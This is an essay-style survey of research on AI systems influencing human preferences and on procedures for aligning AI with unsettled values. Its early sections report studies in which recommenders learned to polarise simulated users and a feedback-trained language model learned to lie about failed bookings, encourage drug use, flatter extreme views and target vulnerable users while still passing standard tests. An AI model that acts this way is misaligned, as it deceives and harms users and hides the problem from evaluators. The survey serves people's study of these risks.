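These arguments show when a program would benefit from influencing people, but a real program might not discover this. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (2021) tested this with a program that recommended political posts to simulated users. The researchers designed these users so that the program could polarise them through the posts and benefit from doing so, which it learned to do.

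*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) compared several recommenders on the same simulated users. A recommender that maximised long-term engagement drove users' preferences towards a single point, and one that considered only the next choice did so less strongly. Preferences stayed more spread out and drifted the other way under random recommendations, which stood in for having no recommender.

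The researchers then trained a recommender with a penalty for shifting people's preferences away from what they would have become under random recommendations. It still kept users engaged. By the researchers' measure of unwanted change, the next-choice recommender did 40 percent worse than the penalised one, and the long-term recommender did 35 percent worse than the next-choice one. The penalised recommender had an advantage because it was trained on that measure. The penalty also discourages good changes that random recommendations would not have produced.

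Both experiments show that a program can find an incentive to change people if one exists. They can't show how strong the incentive is among real people, because the researchers decided how their simulated users would change. The 2022 paper says nobody had yet measured how much harmful influence of this kind occurs in practice.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran a similar test with language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that already had safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, and another language model gave its replies a thumbs up or down on the users' behalf. Training then made the approved kinds of reply more likely.

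| Subject of the conversation | What tended to earn approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| A user's wish to do something harmful, such as take drugs | Support for the wish | To encourage it |
| A booking that failed without the user seeing | Not mentioning the failure | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, for the first time | The user trying it and enjoying it | To leave out the risks |
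| Politics | Agreement | To agree strongly with even extreme views |

These behaviours appeared within a few rounds. In the first of the four settings, Williams and colleagues also tried a population in which only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their background information and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. A company that tested such a model on typical users could easily miss the problem. The manipulative models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for flattery and offensive language.

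Adding safety examples during training helped in some settings, as did using other language models to filter out harmful conversations. But filtering sometimes led the model to manipulate more subtly, and the safety examples improved its test results more than its behaviour.

The simulation probably made vulnerable users easier to identify than real ones would be, because the researchers asked for background details implying that these users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. They also admit that their setup for advice about risky behaviour was unrealistic. But they argue that a model could learn to target users who reward harmful replies even if only a small minority of real users did so. That seems plausible, provided these users give enough feedback and can be identified from what they write.

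Most of the behaviors the model learned did not change users' preferences. When it agreed with users about politics or encouraged drug use, it adapted to what they already wanted. When it lied about a booking, it changed a belief. It came closest to changing a preference when it persuaded undecided users to try something harmful, mainly by leaving out facts. All of these methods earn approval, but only some make a person easier to please next time.

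### Flattery and feedback from real users

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to tell people what they want to hear, for example by confirming their opinions. Williams and colleagues cite studies from 2022 and 2023 that found it in language models, with some evidence that training on human ratings contributes to it. They also cite a 2024 study in which such training led models to mislead the people checking their answers to factual and coding questions. A sycophantic chatbot doesn't necessarily change what people value, but someone whose chatbot always agrees with her may hear fewer reasons to reconsider.

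The clearest evidence from deployment comes from Meta. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a chatbot partly on the heart emojis that users added to its messages. They built a model to predict which messages would receive a heart, then trained two versions of the chatbot to write messages with a high predicted chance of one, while also scoring well on helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned real users to one of these versions or to an ordinary one. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

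| | Ordinary version | Moderate weight on hearts | High weight on hearts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Users rarely give hearts, so the 28 percent increase means about 128 hearts per 100,000 messages instead of 100. The chatbot became more cheerful, and hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. It also learned to say goodbye, because people often use a heart to end a conversation and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one. The version trained with the highest weight on hearts sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to a user who was still typing. The paper's introduction says that the training maintained helpfulness, which is hard to reconcile with a 16 percent fall.

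This shows that a deployed system can learn to get more approval in ways that its designers didn't want and that probably don't help users, but not that anyone's preferences changed. Han and colleagues counted reactions to the chatbot's messages and did not ask users what they wanted before or after. A person who gave more hearts to the cheerful version may have liked cheerfulness all along, and the goodbyes only exploited an existing habit.

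To find out whether such systems change preferences, a company would have to measure people's preferences separately from the feedback it trains on. It could randomly assign people to a version trained on their reactions or to one that wasn't. It could then ask both groups the same questions about what they want, before they start and again several months later. After that, it could give everyone the same version for a while. If the groups still wanted different things, the version they were currently using couldn't explain the difference.

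## Procedures designed for unsettled values

None of Carroll and colleagues' eight objectives can distinguish Bob's case from Diana's, because the scores are the same in both. A procedure that works with unsettled values therefore needs something besides those scores, such as a rule for resolving conflicts or a limit on how far a system may influence anyone. Choosing that addition is a value choice, and the proposals differ in what the choice is and who makes it.

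### Combining one person's judgements

Armstrong's own proposal is to combine a person's many scattered judgements into a single ranking. He has sketched a procedure along these lines:

1. Collect her basic preferences. These are judgements she makes in her own thinking, such as that one outcome is better than another or that an action was a mistake.
2. Collect her meta-preferences, such as a wish to care less about money.
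3. Keep only what she thinks, or would think, in reasonable situations. If a man would have wanted sushi had he walked past a certain restaurant, that counts. What he would want after brain surgery does not.
4. Weight each preference by how strongly she holds it, and reduce the weight of any that her meta-preferences reject.
5. Combine the results into one function that gives every outcome a number.
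6. If she has strong views about how to combine preferences, change the method to fit them.

The third step protects against manipulation, because a person could be led to endorse almost anything in the right situation. It also excludes the conditions that coherent extrapolated volition relies on, which Armstrong considers too far from ordinary life. But it does not exclude the effects of how questions are asked. Both question orders in the Cold War poll were reasonable situations, so the procedure could collect two opposite preferences about Communist reporters from the same person.

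The fifth step also leaves a lot open. Armstrong would add most preferences together, but he treats preferences about what kind of person to be differently, so that a very high score on one cannot easily make up for a very low score on another. Suppose a woman wants to be both honest and kind, and one plan scores 9 for honesty and 1 for kindness, while another scores 4 for each. If we add the scores, the first plan wins by 10 to 8. If we count only the lower score, which is roughly Armstrong's rule for these preferences, the second wins by 4 to 1. He admits that such choices are somewhat arbitrary, and compares his sketch to giving a racing car four wheels, a cockpit and a motor, and leaving an AI to finish the design.

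He accepts this arbitrariness because he doubts that a best synthesis exists and wants only an adequate one. He thinks most people would hate a future in which lives were much shorter or everyone was poor, even if something else improved to compensate. Many syntheses could avoid losses like these. Tom, who might give either £20,000 or £80,000 to charity, could probably accept a synthesis that led to either amount.

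The procedure resolves underdefined and contradictory values, but it deals with changeable values mainly by holding them constant. Armstrong wants a stable result because he expects events would otherwise push an inconsistent agent towards some consistent set of goals, perhaps a bad one. Wei Dai, who also writes on AI alignment, objects that many people have terrible meta-preferences, and that the scheme could lock in their values before anyone has worked out how to do philosophy well. Armstrong replies that in such cases he would give more weight to a person's ordinary preferences. That may help, but it still requires somebody to decide which meta-preferences are terrible.

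### Asking which value is wiser

A synthesis made today may leave out what a person would have learnt next year. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, reject averaging people's values for a similar reason, and instead ask people which values are wiser. They define a value as a set of things that someone pays attention to in a certain kind of choice and cares about for their own sake. When someone picks a restaurant for dinner with an old friend, whether it allows an intimate conversation counts as a value in this sense, but whether it is open does not.

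Their procedure, moral graph elicitation, has four steps.

1. A participant picks one of three difficult questions that someone might put to a chatbot. In one of them, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what to do.
2. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model, interviews the participant about what the chatbot should consider. If she offers a slogan, it asks what she paid attention to in choices of her own. It then writes a short description of her value, which she can edit.
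3. She reads three stories, also written by GPT-4, in which somebody moves from one participant's value to another's. She says whether that person became wiser.
4. If most people who judge a move agree that it was wise, the researchers draw an arrow from the old value to the new one. The values and arrows together form the moral graph.

One value is wiser than another in a given context if someone who learns to choose by it no longer needs the other. The wiser value might clarify what was important about the other, or balance it against something else. To find the wisest values, the researchers use PageRank, a method best known for ranking web pages. An arrow from one value to a wiser one counts for more if the first value itself ranks highly. If people judge A wiser than B, and D wiser than A, both judgements raise D's rank.

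Klingefjord and his co-authors tried this with 500 Americans, chosen to represent the country by age, sex and political affiliation. Each participant typically took 15 minutes. Together they produced 85 values and 100 arrows, with only one small circle of arrows, which the researchers ignored. About 89 percent of participants felt the process represented them well, and 89 percent thought their own value had ended up in a fair position. Participants also said they came away with a clearer idea of what mattered to them. They might say this whether the interview had uncovered a value they already held or helped them form one.

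Voting tends to favour average opinion, and Klingefjord and colleagues hoped their method would rank experts' values highly without anyone choosing the experts. Their evidence is a value called "Informed Autonomy", which rose in the PageRank order as more people took part but slipped slightly in a plain count of votes. It was the most common value in 60 conversations with participants who had had or considered an abortion, though it came from only 22 percent of those conversations, or about 13 people. Many opponents of abortion would also dispute that having considered one makes a person an expert on the question.

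The method treats changes in people's values as possible learning, which suits Callard's music student better than a fixed synthesis would. Its resistance to manipulation is less clear. Participants who began with ideological answers felt as well represented as everyone else, and Klingefjord and colleagues take this as some evidence of robustness. But nobody in the study was trying to manipulate participants, although GPT-4's stories may have done so. The researchers had it write stories that made each move from one value to another look like a gain in wisdom, and they accept that a convincing story might sway people. A simple test would be to give half the participants a story in which somebody moves the other way. If most people approved of both moves, the arrows would reflect the stories more than anyone's values.

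### Agreement written by a machine

Klingefjord's participants judged each other's values without replying to one another. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested an AI mediator that lets people respond to the group. Their study included more than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom. They call the mediator the Habermas Machine, after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people will reach agreement if they deliberate rationally under ideal conditions.

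The members of a group, usually five people, each privately write their opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model drafts many statements that the group might accept. A second model predicts how each member would rank them, and the system uses these predictions to run a simulated election. The members then rank the leading statements themselves and criticize the winner in writing, and the system produces revised versions. Each question takes about 15 minutes.

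In 75 groups, a sixth person also wrote statements and could earn a bonus when the group preferred their statement. The others chose the machine's statement over the human's 56 percent of the time. The human mediators were not professionals, and this comparison left out the round of criticism.

The researchers also measured whether members came to agree on the issue itself. They scored each group as the percentage on one side minus the percentage on the other, so a group split four to one scores 80 − 20 = 60. The average score rose by about eight points after the discussions. In the first of three sets of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 percent. In other groups, where people rated each other's opinions without a mediator, agreement did not change.

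It is unclear how much of the agreement the machine found and how much it produced. People can endorse a group statement that describes their disagreement fairly without resolving it, so the machine may only have found words they could all accept. But people also reported that their positions on the issues moved closer to the group's opinion in 30 percent of rounds and did not change in 60 percent. The agreement that came from these shifts was new, though people may have reached it by learning from each other's reasons.

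In a further experiment, Tessler and colleagues recruited 200 people representative of the British population and had all the groups discuss the same nine questions. Opinion shifted in a consistent direction across the groups on five of them.

| Proposal | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the country | 39% | 51% |
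| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Separate groups would move the same way if discussion uncovered a view that most people already held, or if their shared mediator tended to emphasise the same considerations. Tessler and colleagues checked whether groups that saw more statements leaning to one side moved further towards that side, and found no significant relationship. This is only weak evidence against the second explanation, because the test could have missed a modest effect, and a statement can draw attention to one consideration without leaning to either side. A better test would use mediators built by different teams and question people again months later, for the same reasons that a second deliberative poll would need new briefings.

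Opinion moved more often towards the majority than towards the minority, but minority opinions had a weight of about 36 percent in the machine's revised statements, although minorities made up only 29 percent of group members on average. When the designers pick a rule for the simulated election, they make a value choice about how much weight minority opinions should have. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation* describes an earlier version that tried several rules, including one that gave everyone's approval equal weight and another based only on the least satisfied member. The essay adds that the system may predict preferences less accurately for people who write in non-standard English, in which case even a fair voting rule would be applied to inaccurate votes.

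### Norms for a role

People who disagree about prisons or asylum may still agree on how an AI system should behave. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) proposes that AI systems should follow norms suited to their social roles instead of maximising anyone's preferences. Everyone with a stake in a system would negotiate its norms, which would differ from system to system. A general-purpose assistant would aim to act as people think a good assistant should.

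This could distinguish Bob's case from Diana's. People hire a personal trainer to push them when they are tired, so a norm for trainers could allow the nudge that Diana doesn't currently want. A norm for news services could still forbid turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, since that is not what people use a news service for.

Norms also depend less on people having settled values. Someone who has never decided how much privacy to give up for safety may still be sure that their email provider shouldn't secretly read their messages. And if people's values change, they can renegotiate the norms.

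However, people can firmly accept a norm, such as evenhandedness in the Cold War poll, that still leaves the answer open. They may also be undecided about the norm itself, especially for new roles such as an AI companion, and its wording could then influence whether they accept it. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' main value choice is to rely on agreement between stakeholders, since someone must decide who the stakeholders are and what counts as agreement.

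### Limits on how preferences change

Kanwal and Tran's proposal, Constructive Alignment, requires an AI system to manage changes in a person's preferences. It divides preferences into four layers: immediate wants, practical goals, commitments tied to identity, and general values. The system tries to improve the person's well-being over time, but only in ways that satisfy five constraints.

| Constraint | What it requires | What someone has to decide |
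|---|---|---|
| Inner coherence | The system must not cause too much conflict between the layers | How much conflict is too much |
| Reflective endorsement | The person must not regret the result too much at the end | When the end is, and how to measure regret |
| Bounded influence | Her preferences must stay close to where they would have gone under a baseline | The baseline and the permitted distance |
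| Epistemic integrity | Factual errors that shape her preferences must not increase | What counts as an error |
| Empowerment under uncertainty | The less certain the system is about what she wants, the more it must protect her future options | Which options matter |

Kanwal and Tran present these as one possible set of constraints and leave the decisions in the last column open. Their proposal is an untested mathematical sketch. It addresses changeable and manipulable values more directly than the other proposals do, so it is worth checking whether the constraints would stop the kinds of influence people worry about.

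Reflective endorsement would not protect Alice, because she came to approve of how her assistant had soothed her worries about food. Epistemic integrity would not stop a persuader who tells only selected truths, as in Moore and colleagues' game, because correcting some of a person's mistaken beliefs makes none of her beliefs less accurate.

That leaves bounded influence to do much of the work. As Kanwal and Tran write it, this constraint compares a person's average expected preferences with and without the system's influence:

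distance between E[*θ*<sub>t</sub>] under the system and E[*θ*<sub>t</sub>] under the baseline ≤ *δ*.

Here *θ*<sub>t</sub> is her state of preference at time *t*, E is its average over possible outcomes, and *δ* is the limit. A second limit applies to the sum of these distances over time. Suppose a woman is at 0 on a political scale from −10 to 10 and would stay there without the system. If the system has an equal chance of moving her to −8 or 8, her average position is still 0, so the constraint allows the shift. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome before taking the average would fix this.

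Choosing the baseline is harder. Kanwal and Tran suggest that for an educational system, it might be what a human tutor would do. They accept that no intervention is a poor baseline for someone with an addiction, because it would protect the addiction from anyone trying to help.

### Keeping choices open

Empowerment under uncertainty resembles a more general policy of avoiding irreversible decisions while values are unsettled. For example, suppose a town has to decide whether to flood a valley for a reservoir. Flooding is worth 10 if the residents come to care more about water and −10 if they come to care more about the valley, and each is equally likely. Leaving the valley alone is worth 0. If the town decides now, flooding is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (−10) = 0 on average. If it waits a year, which lowers the value of either outcome by 2, and then does what the residents want, the average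 is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × (−2) = 3.

The calculation assumes that next year's values are a better guide than today's, which is plausible if the residents learn more about the valley. But if their answer depends on which side spends more on advertising, the town will have given up 2 and learned only which side won the campaign.

Waiting can also cause irreversible losses. A patient who postpones an operation may lose the chance to have it, and while the town waits, some residents may have to move away for lack of water. So the policy requires a value judgment about which losses matter most. It may also be hard to follow when others are in a hurry. Wei Dai has argued that unless people solve the underlying philosophical problems in time, they may need global coordination to stop competition from forcing them to lock in their values early.

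He has also warned that AI systems could corrupt human values even if they mean well. For example, a person might ask a helpful system for its honest opinion and get moral arguments that are very persuasive but wrong. Keeping the valley dry preserves the town's options but not the residents' ability to choose well between them, so the cautious policy also has to protect the conditions in which people form their values, such as access to people who disagree with them.

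### Changing the result before anyone measures it

Most of these procedures assume that nobody has tampered with the population whose values they use. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, describes how someone could. He uses "manipulation" more broadly than most philosophers do, for any action that changes society's combined values in a way that suits whoever takes it. Such manipulation can affect whose values count, what the AI system records those values to be, and how it combines them.

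| Target | While designers build the system | Once the system is in use |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts | Include only allies | Kill opponents or keep them from taking part |
| What their values are | Ask loaded questions | Force opponents to adopt other values |
| How to combine them | Draw the groups to favour one side, as in gerrymandering | – |

In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive. A rival country then kills the first country's population, so the AI follows the killers' values. Past violence also affects any count of people's values, though less directly. Baum notes that Indigenous peoples tend to place more value on nature and future generations, and that without genocide they would be a much larger share of humanity today.

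Moral graph elicitation and the Habermas Machine are both vulnerable because their results depend on who takes part and how the system questions them. The Habermas Machine also gives people a reason to misrepresent their views. Baum cites a 1970s result that, under common conditions, no voting method can remove the incentive to vote tactically. A person's written opinion works like a ballot in the Habermas Machine, so she might gain by exaggerating it. Ranking the statements limits this incentive, since strong feelings don't earn her extra votes, but cannot eliminate it.

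Someone who wanted to influence negotiated norms could try to control who counts as a stakeholder. That tactic wouldn't work on Armstrong's synthesis, because it starts with one person. But years of propaganda would change what that person thinks in ordinary situations, and the synthesis accepts those situations as reasonable. Kanwal and Tran limit the AI's influence but not a government's. If a government has already forced people to give up their traditions, a baseline of no further intervention would protect the result. Delay gives manipulators more time, and announcing a date for measuring everyone's values would give them a deadline.

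Not all influence of this kind is bad. Teaching ethics changes society's combined values, and so did giving women the vote. To oppose only the bad kinds, designers need a standard for telling them apart. Baum argues that they cannot take this standard from society's combined values, because those values depend partly on which influences the designers permit. They could use a separate ethical principle, or a hybrid in which the AI mainly tries to increase total well-being and follows people's values where doing so reduces well-being only slightly. A hybrid would limit the damage from manipulated values, but the designers would still choose the principle, and Baum points out that when several rules are defensible, designers can pick whichever gives the result they already wanted.
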